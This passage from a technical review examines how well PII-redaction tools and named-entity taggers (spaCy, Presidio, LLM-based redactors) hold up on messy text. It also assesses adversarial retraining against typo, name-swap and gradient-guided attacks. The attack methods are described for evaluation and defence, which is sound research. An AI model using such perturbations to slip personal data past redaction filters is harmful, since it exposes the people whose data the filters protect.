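| Email address | not scored | 100% → 95.2% | 100% → 93.8% |
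| Social security number | not scored | 100% → 100% | 100% → 92.2% |
| Credit card number | not scored | 90.0% → 70.0% | 100% → 54.3% |

F1 over all types fell from 75.5 to 69.1 for spaCy, from 81.8 to 76.2 for Presidio and from 92.1 to 84.8 for Qwen. These totals cannot be used to rank the systems, because Zafar and Nowaczyk scored each one only on the types it fully supports. Presidio uses spaCy to find people and places, so the two have identical results for those types, and the experiment has only two independent results on names.

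All three systems found fewer than half of the locations in the messy texts, which often run the town together with a street address. That is a more likely cause of the drop in recall than invented town names such as "Kellieborough", which Zafar and Nowaczyk give as the main cause. The models cannot have seen these names before, but the tidy texts also contain invented names from the same program, so unfamiliarity does not explain the drop.

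Part of Qwen's fall comes from the scoring. Qwen often marked a whole address, including the town, as one item, and the scoring counted the town as missed. It also labelled many credit card numbers as social security numbers. A redaction tool would have deleted the data in both cases, so the true exposure would be lower than Qwen's overall miss rate of 21.3%, which Zafar and Nowaczyk treat as a measure of exposed data. However, they count a name as found if the system marks any part of it, so a surname could remain legible without counting as an error.

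Many of spaCy's errors also appeared in older tests. It missed places with unfamiliar names, as taggers did on OntoRock, and labelled places such as "East David" as people. Where punctuation was missing, it included the text after a name, marking "Kimberly Snyder DVM dob" as one person. (DVM is a veterinary degree, and "dob" means date of birth.) Typing errors lowered its F1 the most, to 52.2.

Qwen, by contrast, had an F1 of 86.9 on texts with typing errors, slightly above its average for all the messy texts. It missed more than a fifth of people's names, but it missed even more in the tidy texts, so messy writing was not the cause. Qwen also failed in some ways that the older systems did not. It returned output that the program could not read for 14 of the 560 texts, and it sometimes reported no personal data in a chatty message that contained a name and an email address.

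Zafar and Nowaczyk propose running all three kinds of detector and merging their results, but they do not test this. Merging should reduce missed items where the detectors miss different ones, but their false alarms could also add up. For example, about half of the dates of birth that Presidio reported in the messy texts were wrong, because it marked stray numbers as dates.

### Longer documents with a human comparison

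*REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) uses documents closer to those that organisations handle. Of the 200 documents, 101 come from real sources, such as government forms and medical reports, although the researchers used language models to fill in plausible personal data. The others, including emails and server logs, are synthetic. The benchmark therefore reproduces much of the ordinary variation in document layout and length, but less of the variation in the personal data.

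Brynjólfsson and colleagues mention obfuscation as one of the difficulties the benchmark can help to check. However, they divide the documents into categories such as legal text, medical text and program code, with none for obfuscated data, so the scores do not show how well a detector resists evasion.

People marked each sensitive item as either mandatory to remove or dependent on the context. The benchmark's measure, the R-Score, is

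R = C / (M + K + F)

where M is the number of mandatory items and C is how many of them the tool covers, with partial credit for partly covered items. K is a penalty for covering only part of a context-dependent item, and F is a penalty for deleting harmless text. If a document has ten mandatory items and a tool covers nine of them but also deletes one harmless phrase, the score is 9/(10 + 1), or 0.82.

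Large language models had the highest mean scores, with 0.71 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.66 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a much smaller tagger, scored 0.58, and Piiranha scored 0.34. The researchers also asked 85 people to redact parts of some of the documents. On the 48 documents used for comparison, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81, the participants' most common decisions scored 0.77, and Privacy Filter scored 0.64.

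The participants were not experts, and they disagreed about what counts as private. They removed 89.4% of the mandatory items but only 47.7% of the context-dependent ones. A low score on this benchmark can therefore reflect poor judgement about privacy as well as a failure to recognise names. The scores do not separate errors by cause, so they do not show whether the failures resemble those of BERT-era taggers.

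Averages also hide complete failures. The language model GLM-5.1 had a median score of 0.72 but scored zero on at least a fifth of the documents. This pattern suggests that it sometimes produced no usable edits, much as Qwen sometimes produced unreadable output.

### Names left in real police reports

The best evidence on ordinary variation comes from *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026). A California law passed in 2022 requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a version of the case without names, mentions of race or descriptions of skin colour. Walia and colleagues developed bc2, which uses the language model GPT-4.1 to remove this information. They compared it with other tools on police reports, which prosecutors read when deciding on charges.

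The sample contains 1,067 reports from 88 jurisdictions in the United States. In each report, the researchers examined the narrative, the free-text account of what happened, and kept only reports with narratives of at least 250 words. They also excluded reports from which officials had already removed information. No one altered the text to make it harder. A narrative counts as a failure if even one name remains:

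| Tool | How it finds names | Narratives with at least one name left | Miss rate per name, if each narrative had 25 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Patterns and a tagger | 71.3% | 4.9% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Tagger | 66.6% | 4.3% |
| GABRIEL | Language model (GPT-5.4) | 22.8% | 1.0% |
| bc2, first version | Language model (GPT-4.1) | 11.1% | 0.5% |
| bc2, revised version | Language model (GPT-4.1) | 2.1% | 0.08% |

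The last column assumes independent misses and 25 names per narrative, because Walia and colleagues do not report the actual number of names. It shows how a fairly good tagger can fail on most documents. Presidio's 4.9% is close to the share of people's names that it missed in Zafar and Nowaczyk's messy texts, but this match depends on the assumed 25 names.

Privacy Filter's results show how averages can mislead. On the legal documents in RedactionBench, it had a higher mean score than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.78 against 0.72), but in the police reports it left at least one name unredacted in two thirds of the narratives.

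These results also qualify Zafar and Nowaczyk's finding that a language model was worse than spaCy at finding people. Their model had 3 billion parameters and was given no examples in the prompt, whereas the larger models in the police-report study missed far fewer names than the taggers did. Changing the prompt also helped, without any retraining. After Walia and colleagues revised bc2's instructions to cover errors they had found, the share of narratives that still contained a name fell from 11.1% to 2.1%.

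The 2.1% is probably too low, however, because Walia and colleagues used the same reports to find bc2's errors and to measure the improvement. They acknowledge that this may make the result look better than it is. The other tools were not adjusted in this way. GABRIEL's task is also slightly different, because it replaces names with invented ones, which the researchers turned into neutral placeholders before the comparison.

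Another language model, GPT-5.5, judged whether any names remained. To correct for its mistakes, a person checked 103 documents, but only 25 of them had at least 250 words, the minimum length for the comparison. If the true failure rate were 2.1%, 25 documents would contain about 0.5 failures on average. Even if the reviewer had found none, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 11%. The human check also appears to cover only the original texts and bc2's output, so the figures for the other tools seem to depend entirely on GPT-5.5's judgments. Still, an error of this size is much too small to explain the gap between bc2 and the two taggers.

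Walia and colleagues do not sort the missed names by cause, so it is unclear whether Presidio and Privacy Filter failed for the same reasons as BERT-era taggers. Police reports do contain some of the same difficulties. The researchers mention "Will", which can be a name or a verb, and they told GPT-5.5 to look for lower-case names and first names that occur only once.

Failure rates recorded in daily use are lower but hard to interpret. Prosecutors' offices used bc2 on at least 119,030 cases in 2025 and noted incomplete redaction in about 0.7% of the reports it processed. These figures include only failures that someone noticed and recorded. Missed race-related information stopped the review in 678 of 17,933 cases (3.8%) in Contra Costa County, but in only two of 10,737 in San Luis Obispo County. Such a large difference suggests that the offices checked for or recorded failures differently.

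## Does retraining on adversarial examples make taggers more robust?

Developers whose tagger misses names can repair its output, as TIN does, or change the tagger itself, usually by adversarial retraining. They attack the tagger on its own training texts, add the altered texts to the training data with their correct tags, and train again. The benefit is easy to overestimate, because a retrained tagger may have learned only the particular typos or names in the new examples.

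### Five tests of a retrained tagger

A convincing evaluation would include five tests:

- The same attack, run afresh on the retrained tagger. Sentences left over from the attack on the old tagger are easier, because the search chose them for the old tagger's weaknesses.
- A stronger search. With more time or access to the model's gradients, an attacker may find errors that the original attack no longer finds.
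- An unseen attack. A tagger trained on swapped letters may still fail when someone inserts letters or replaces a name.
- Clean text. Retraining should not make the tagger worse on unaltered sentences.
- Real text with natural variation, such as people's own spelling mistakes. Artificial alterations may not resemble it.

The earliest studies did not show that retraining makes models much more robust. Yasunaga and colleagues tested only on clean text, and Han and colleagues found that their parser was almost as easy to fool after retraining as before.

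Seven studies published from 2021 to 2025 tested more. The attacks in four of them have already come up. In the other three, training was a larger part of the work. Udomcharoenchaikit, Boonkwan and Vateekul (2022), in *Towards improving the robustness of sequential labeling models against typographical adversarial examples*, trained taggers on misspellings in English, Thai and German. Srinivasan and Vajjala (2023), in *A Multilingual Evaluation of NER Robustness to Adversarial Inputs*, compared two ways of training in English, German and Hindi. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Universal Information Extraction*, retrained a language model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows which tests each group ran:

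| Work | Same attack | Stronger search | Unseen attack | Clean text | Real text from a new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simoncini and Spanakis | Run afresh | No | No | Yes | No |
| Lin and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reich and colleagues | Fixed test set | No | Yes | Yes | 50 examples |
| Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues | Run afresh | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not for NER |
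| Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues | Unclear if afresh | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Srinivasan and Vajjala | Fixed test set | No | No | Yes | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | Fixed test set | No | No | Yes | Yes |

### Running the same attack again

Simoncini and Spanakis simulated a project with little data by training BERT on 5,000 sentences, a third of CoNLL-2003. They attacked this tagger on its own training sentences with BERT-Attack, which replaces context words, and with the version of DeepWordBug that can misspell names. Each sentence gave at most one adversarial example. They then retrained the tagger from scratch with the examples added and ran the same attack on the new tagger, using the 256 test sentences from their main comparison:

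| Attack | Examples added | F1 under attack | Sentences fooled | Entities wrong in fooled sentences | F1 on clean text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 0 | 51 | 89% | 78% | 90 |
| DeepWordBug | 500 | 72 | 84% | 71% | 90 |
| DeepWordBug | 2,000 | 79 | 82% | 67% | 90 |
| BERT-Attack | 0 | 89 | 20% | 55% | 90 |
| BERT-Attack | 500 | 94 | 16% | 52% | 91 |
| BERT-Attack | 1,000 | 94 | 12% | 50% | 91 |

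After retraining, the tagger's F1 against DeepWordBug rose by 28 points, but the share of sentences that fooled it fell by only 7 points. F1 can improve more than this share falls because a sentence counts as fooling the tagger if even one entity is wrong. For example, if the old tagger mislabels all four names in an attacked sentence and the retrained tagger mislabels only one, three more names are correct but the sentence still counts.

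This explains only part of the difference. Multiplying the share of sentences that fooled the tagger by the share of entities it got wrong in those sentences gives 69% before retraining and 55% after. The share of entities that the tagger failed to find correctly fell much further, from 50% to 21%, possibly because the multiplication weights every sentence equally, while F1 weights every entity equally. If the tagger improved most on sentences with many entities, F1 would improve more than the product.

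The treatment of B and I tags may be another reason. In these runs, SeqAttack's ordinary goal function counted a change from B-ORG to I-ORG as a success. The scoring program, seqeval, accepts an I tag as the start of an entity by default, so F1 may still count the same name as correct. Some of the sentences still counted as successful attacks may therefore contain no real error.

Simoncini and Spanakis conclude that adversarial training gives significant protection with little or no loss of performance on ordinary text. The loss was indeed small, but whether the protection is enough depends on how the tagger is used. Raising F1 under attack from 51 to 79 is a large improvement for a program that indexes companies in the news. It is not enough for removing patients' names, because the attack still succeeded on 82% of sentences, although in some of these the tagger gave a name the wrong type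 rather than missing it.

BERT-Attack's success rate fell by a larger proportion, from about 51 of the 256 sentences to about 31. But the starting rate of about 20% was lower than expected, since the attack had fooled the fully trained tagger on 44% of sentences, and a tagger with a third of the training data should have been easier to fool. The attack had 60 seconds per sentence here instead of 120, which probably explains much of the difference. With the longer limit, it might have fooled the retrained tagger more often too. The experiment also tested each retrained tagger only against the attack that produced its extra examples, so it does not show whether training on typos helps against replaced words.

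Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues trained a BERT tagger on examples from their own attack, which replaces the words with the highest attribution scores. F1 under attack rose by about 8% on CoNLL-2003, where the attack could replace up to three words, and by about 18% on OntoNotes. The training helped more when the attack replaced more words. The abstract gives both figures without saying they apply to attacked text, so a reader could mistake them for gains on ordinary sentences. The paper gives no F1 on clean text after training.

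It is also unclear whether they reran the attack on the retrained tagger. Even if they did, the replacement names for the training and test sentences come from the same Wikidata categories, so the tagger may already have seen many of the names in the attack. They tested disentanglement, the step that separates names from their context, only for its effect on the attack, so its effect on training is unknown.

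### Training on typos and testing with a stronger search

Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues trained a BiLSTM-CRF tagger that uses vectors from ELMo, which reads words letter by letter. They tested it on NER, chunking and part-of-speech tagging in English, and on part-of-speech tagging in Thai and German.

At the start of each pass through the training data, a program makes a new misspelled copy of every sentence. It changes words of at least four letters by swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting a letter, substituting one, or changing a capital. The tagger then learns from both versions. If X is the clean sentence, Xₚ the misspelled copy, y their shared tags and θ the tagger's parameters, the loss is

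L = L(θ; X, y) + 0.2 L(θ; Xₚ, y)

They also tried adding a triplet loss, which face recognition systems use to keep pictures of the same person close together. Here it applies to whole sentences. The tagger averages its internal vectors for the words of a sentence and scales the result to length 1. Let c be this vector for the clean sentence, p for its misspelled copy and r for a randomly chosen sentence. The added loss is

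L_triplet = max(0, ‖c − p‖² − ‖c − r‖² + 0.2)

The loss is zero when the squared distance from the clean sentence to its copy is at least 0.2 less than the squared distance from the clean sentence to the random sentence. If the two squared distances are 0.5 and 0.6, the loss is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1, and training moves the copy closer to the clean sentence or the random sentence further away.

The main test used only misspellings made by inserting letters, a kind of typo left out of training. One version of the test text had random insertions. The other came from a white-box search, which uses the tagger's gradients to find the word to which the loss is most sensitive, gives that word the insertion that raises the loss most, and repeats until it has altered every eligible word. Because the gradients come from the tagger under test, the search looks for each retrained tagger's own weak points.

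Training on typos reduced the damage from both kinds of insertion in all three tasks and all three languages, and performance on clean text stayed about the same. This is better evidence than SeqAttack's, because the test typos were of a new kind and were found by a stronger search than the random process that made the training examples. But the new typos still resembled the old ones, so the experiment does not show whether such training would help against replaced names or context words.

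The triplet loss improved results further only in chunking. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues suggest that a constraint on the whole sentence helps chunking more than it helps tasks that tag single words or scattered names, because chunks make up a large part of a sentence.

Even in chunking, many errors remained after retraining. The ordinary tagger mislabelled 4.6% of the words in prepositional phrases on clean text and 98.5% under the white-box search. A tagger trained with typos and the triplet loss still mislabelled 51.3% under the same search. English has few prepositions, so a tagger can learn them as fixed words and then fail on a misspelling such as "Dhespite".

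Retraining generally helped, but in German part-of-speech tagging, training on typos could make the tagger worse at recognising proper nouns under attack. German capitalises all nouns, and training on text with wrong capitals may have taught the tagger to ignore a useful clue. This matters for NER too, although in English NER the same training reduced errors on attacked names, especially place names.

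Running a simple spelling corrector before the tagger worked better against the artificial typos than any of the training methods, and combining the two approaches worked better still. Retraining should therefore be compared with correction as well as with doing nothing.

### Attacks that differ from the training examples

Learning to ignore an inserted letter is easier for a tagger than recognising a name that was not in its training data. Lin and colleagues retrained RoBERTa-CRF, the strongest tagger in their RockNER study, in three ways, none of which used RockNER's own attack to make the training examples. They then tested it on their altered OntoNotes text.

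Entity switching replaces each name with one of the same type from another training sentence. Random masking replaces each letter of a name with a random letter but keeps the capitalization and small words such as "of", so "Bank of Portugal" might become "Xudr of Wkzpqeni". Mixing up joins the start of one sentence, up to and including a name, to the text that follows a name of the same type in another sentence. For example, it can combine "Maria Silva joined Acme" and "Norsk Hydro reported a loss" into "Maria Silva joined Acme reported a loss".

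| Training | Original text | New names | New contexts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |
| Entity switching | 91.4 | 64.7 | 85.7 | 59.1 |
| Random masking | 92.6 | 66.3 | 86.4 | 60.0 |
| Mixing up | 92.0 | 61.1 | 86.9 | 56.5 |

Random masking did best, but it recovered only 2.9 of the 29 points the tagger had lost on new names. Lin and colleagues suggest that masking exposes the tagger to more name patterns and makes it rely more on context. That would fit the small drop on new contexts, from 87.2 to 86.4, since a tagger that relies more on the surrounding words should do worse when they change. But the tagger may also have learned that any unfamiliar capitalised string is a name, which would help it find names but not decide their type. The F1 scores cannot separate the two effects.

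Some of the gain may come from RockNER's filter, which selected names that the original taggers had mislabelled. An ordinary RoBERTa-CRF retrained from a different random start might also do slightly better on those names, but the comparison doesn't include one as a control.

Entity switching probably helped less because it reuses names from the training text. *PeerDA* (2022) describes another method with this limitation, which creates new examples using other entities of the same type from the training set. The method did not work well against RockNER's new names, which the paper attributes to the lack of outside names.

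Reich and colleagues trained BERT on sentences altered so that the correct label changes, for example by replacing "Brazil" with "Brazil University". A program generated these sentences using lists of words that form organisation names, surnames that turn a word into a person's name, and phrases that fit the new entity type. Unlike the test sentences, the training examples were not checked by hand.

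To keep the tagger from simply learning the inserted phrases, they used mixup, which blends each original sentence with its altered version inside the network. If h and h′ are the internal vectors of the two versions at one of BERT's later layers, and y and y′ their tags, the tagger trains on

ĥ = λh + (1 − λ)h′ and ŷ = λy + (1 − λ)y′

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.8 and the tags are B-LOC in the original and B-ORG in the altered version, the target is 80% B-LOC and 20% B-ORG. The blended examples are meant to make the tagger's decisions change gradually between the two versions.

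The table gives F1 for training with all eligible examples:

| Training | CoNLL-2003 | Expert-guided test set | OntoNotes sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 90.8 | 71.8 | 58.7 |
| Expert-guided examples | 90.5 | 87.7 | 57.8 |
| Expert-guided examples with mixup | 90.5 | 90.2 | 67.1 |
| TextFlint's alterations | 87.3 | 59.1 | 69.1 |
| Worst-case changes to word vectors | 91.8 | 70.1 | Training failed |

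Training on the expert-guided examples raised F1 on the matching test set by about 16 points, and using only a tenth of them worked almost as well (86.2 F1). But the same rules generated the training and test examples. Reich and colleagues left a quarter of the phrases out of training, so the tagger could have seen most of them before the test. Learning that "University" often completes an organisation's name is useful, but narrower than learning to infer entity types from context.

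Training on TextFlint's alterations lowered F1 on the expert-guided test set by almost 13 points. TextFlint mostly changes names while keeping their type, so it may have taught the tagger to ignore the kind of change used in that test set. Incorrect tags could also have contributed, if CrossCategory keeps the old tag when it inserts a name of another type. They might also explain why training on TextFlint's alterations lowered F1 on clean text by 3.5 points.

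Embedding-space adversarial training gave the best result on clean text but slightly lowered F1 on the altered sentences. This supports the earlier conclusion that its main benefit is regularisation.

### When the training data overlaps with the test

Srinivasan and Vajjala report gains on both altered and original text. They made the altered text by exchanging names of the same type throughout the test set and using a masked language model to replace up to three context words per sentence. They put 60% of these sentences into training and kept 40% for testing. One version of the training starts again from the original data plus the new examples. The other continues training the existing tagger on the new examples alone, which suits developers who no longer have the original data. They averaged F1 over ten runs:

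| Language and text | Before | Continued training | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, original | 91 | 90 | 90 |
| English, altered | 82 | 87 | 87 |
| German, original | 83 | 84 | 89 |
| German, altered | 75 | 81 | 85 |
| Hindi, original | 62 | 64 | 70 |
| Hindi, altered | 48 | 55 | 58 |

Srinivasan and Vajjala suggest that full retraining helps more when the original tagger is weak, as in German and Hindi. But the added examples are altered test sentences. If the original sentences were still in the test set, the tagger had already been trained on much of the test wording, with correct tags. Part of the gain, 6 points in German and 8 in Hindi, may therefore come from memorizing test text.

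The altered test sentences have a similar problem, because exchanging names across the whole test set can put the same name in both the 60% used for training and the 40% used for testing. To avoid both problems, developers should make the new examples only from the training text and draw replacement names for the test from a separate list.

### Real misspellings

Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues also tested their typo training on text with misspellings made by people. One set consisted of Thai tweets, each with at least one spelling error, and the other of German sentences from the same collection as the training text. For this test they trained on all their types of typo, including insertions.

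Training on typos, with or without the triplet loss, gave no statistically significant improvement on the Thai tweets. The original tagger was trained on technical papers, so differences in topic and style may have caused more errors than misspellings. The set of tweets was also small, so a modest gain would be hard to detect.

On the German sentences, the ordinary tagger already had an F1 above 98, so it had almost no room to improve. Only about 4% of the words in these sentences were misspelled, while the artificial test altered every eligible word. Results on the artificial test are therefore weak evidence of how much retraining would help a tagger on ordinary careless writing.

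The spelling corrector, which had worked well on artificial typos, did not help on either set and sometimes made the tagger worse. Both sets were for part-of-speech tagging, so the results do not show whether training on typos helps a tagger find names in misspelled text.

### Retraining a large language model

RUIE-Bench, the benchmark that Zhu and colleagues built, brings these questions to newer models. It covers NER, relation extraction and event detection, the task of finding words that report events, such as "visited" in an account of a meeting. It has 12,700 altered examples, of which 5,000 are for NER. These come from 1,000 sentences in CoNLL-2003 and two other datasets, each with five alterations:

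- GPT-4 replaces a name with another of the same type.
- GPT-4 proposes new words for up to four words of the context.
- GPT-4 adds related information to the sentence without adding names.
- A program puts typos into one to three long words.
- A program changes all letters to lower case except the first letter of the sentence.

People checked the altered sentences, and Zhu and colleagues regenerated any that had errors. This makes the benchmark less likely to penalise a model for a correct answer. They also kept sentences that an alteration could not change, which would make the alterations look slightly less harmful.

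They retrained KnowCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model that extracts information by writing it as program code. After ordinary training on the benchmark's source datasets, they made altered copies of the training text in the same ways. One version of the model trained on all of them together with the original data. The other used what Zhu and colleagues call loss-guided data augmentation:

1. Calculate the model's loss on every altered training example.
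2. Train the model further on the 10% with the highest loss.
3. Calculate the losses again with the new model and train on the highest 5%.
4. Stop when another round adds less than 0.3 points to F1 on validation text.

The process stopped after two rounds, having used 15% of the altered examples. The table gives F1 for NER. The last row is a sample of unaltered OntoNotes sentences, a dataset that was not part of the training:

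| Test text | Ordinary training | All altered examples | Loss-guided 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4 | 85.9 | 86.1 |
| Replaced names | 73.8 | 81.3 | 81.2 |
| Changed context | 80.1 | 83.5 | 84.9 |
| Added information | 81.1 | 86.4 | 86.5 |
| Typos | 82.1 | 86.1 | 85.6 |
| Lower case | 79.0 | 84.6 | 83.8 |
| OntoNotes | 64.9 | 62.8 | 67.2 |

Both retrained versions of the model improved on every alteration and on the original text. After retraining, replacing names lowered the model's score by about 5 points instead of almost 11. The smaller set of examples worked as well as the full set, which matters because training a model of this size is expensive.

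However, the same methods produced the training and test alterations. GPT-4 may often choose the same familiar names as replacements, so the model may have learned some of the test names during training. Replacing names lowered the loss-guided model's score by only 0.5 points on CoNLL-2003, but by 6.3 on WikiANN, a dataset of Wikipedia text. A list of obscure names like RockNER's would be a harder test. Selecting examples by high loss finds difficult ones only among those already made, and no one searched for new alterations that would fool the retrained model, as an attacker could.

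On OntoNotes, training on all the altered examples lowered F1 for NER by 2.1 points, while loss-guided training raised it by 2.3. Zhu and colleagues conclude from averages over three tasks that adversarial examples improve generalisation, but for NER this holds only for the loss-guided version. They suspect that the full set led to overfitting. They do not give the size of the OntoNotes sample, so a change of about 2 points could be due to chance. The test also measures how well the model handles a new source of text, not how well it withstands the kinds of variation it was trained on.

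Selecting examples by loss can favour mislabelled ones. If an alteration changes the right answer but the old tags remain, a good model's predictions will differ from those tags and its loss will be high, so the method would select the faulty example for training. Checking the selected 15% by hand would take less work than checking the whole set and would remove the errors most likely to do harm.

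*SSDAU* (2026) presents a method for generating extra training text for systems that jointly extract names and the relations between them. The method preserves the structure of the annotated information. On NYT, a relation extraction dataset, models trained with it lost less F1 on altered text than models trained with several conventional methods. It also had the best average results when every method produced the same amount of extra text, so its advantage did not come simply from more data.
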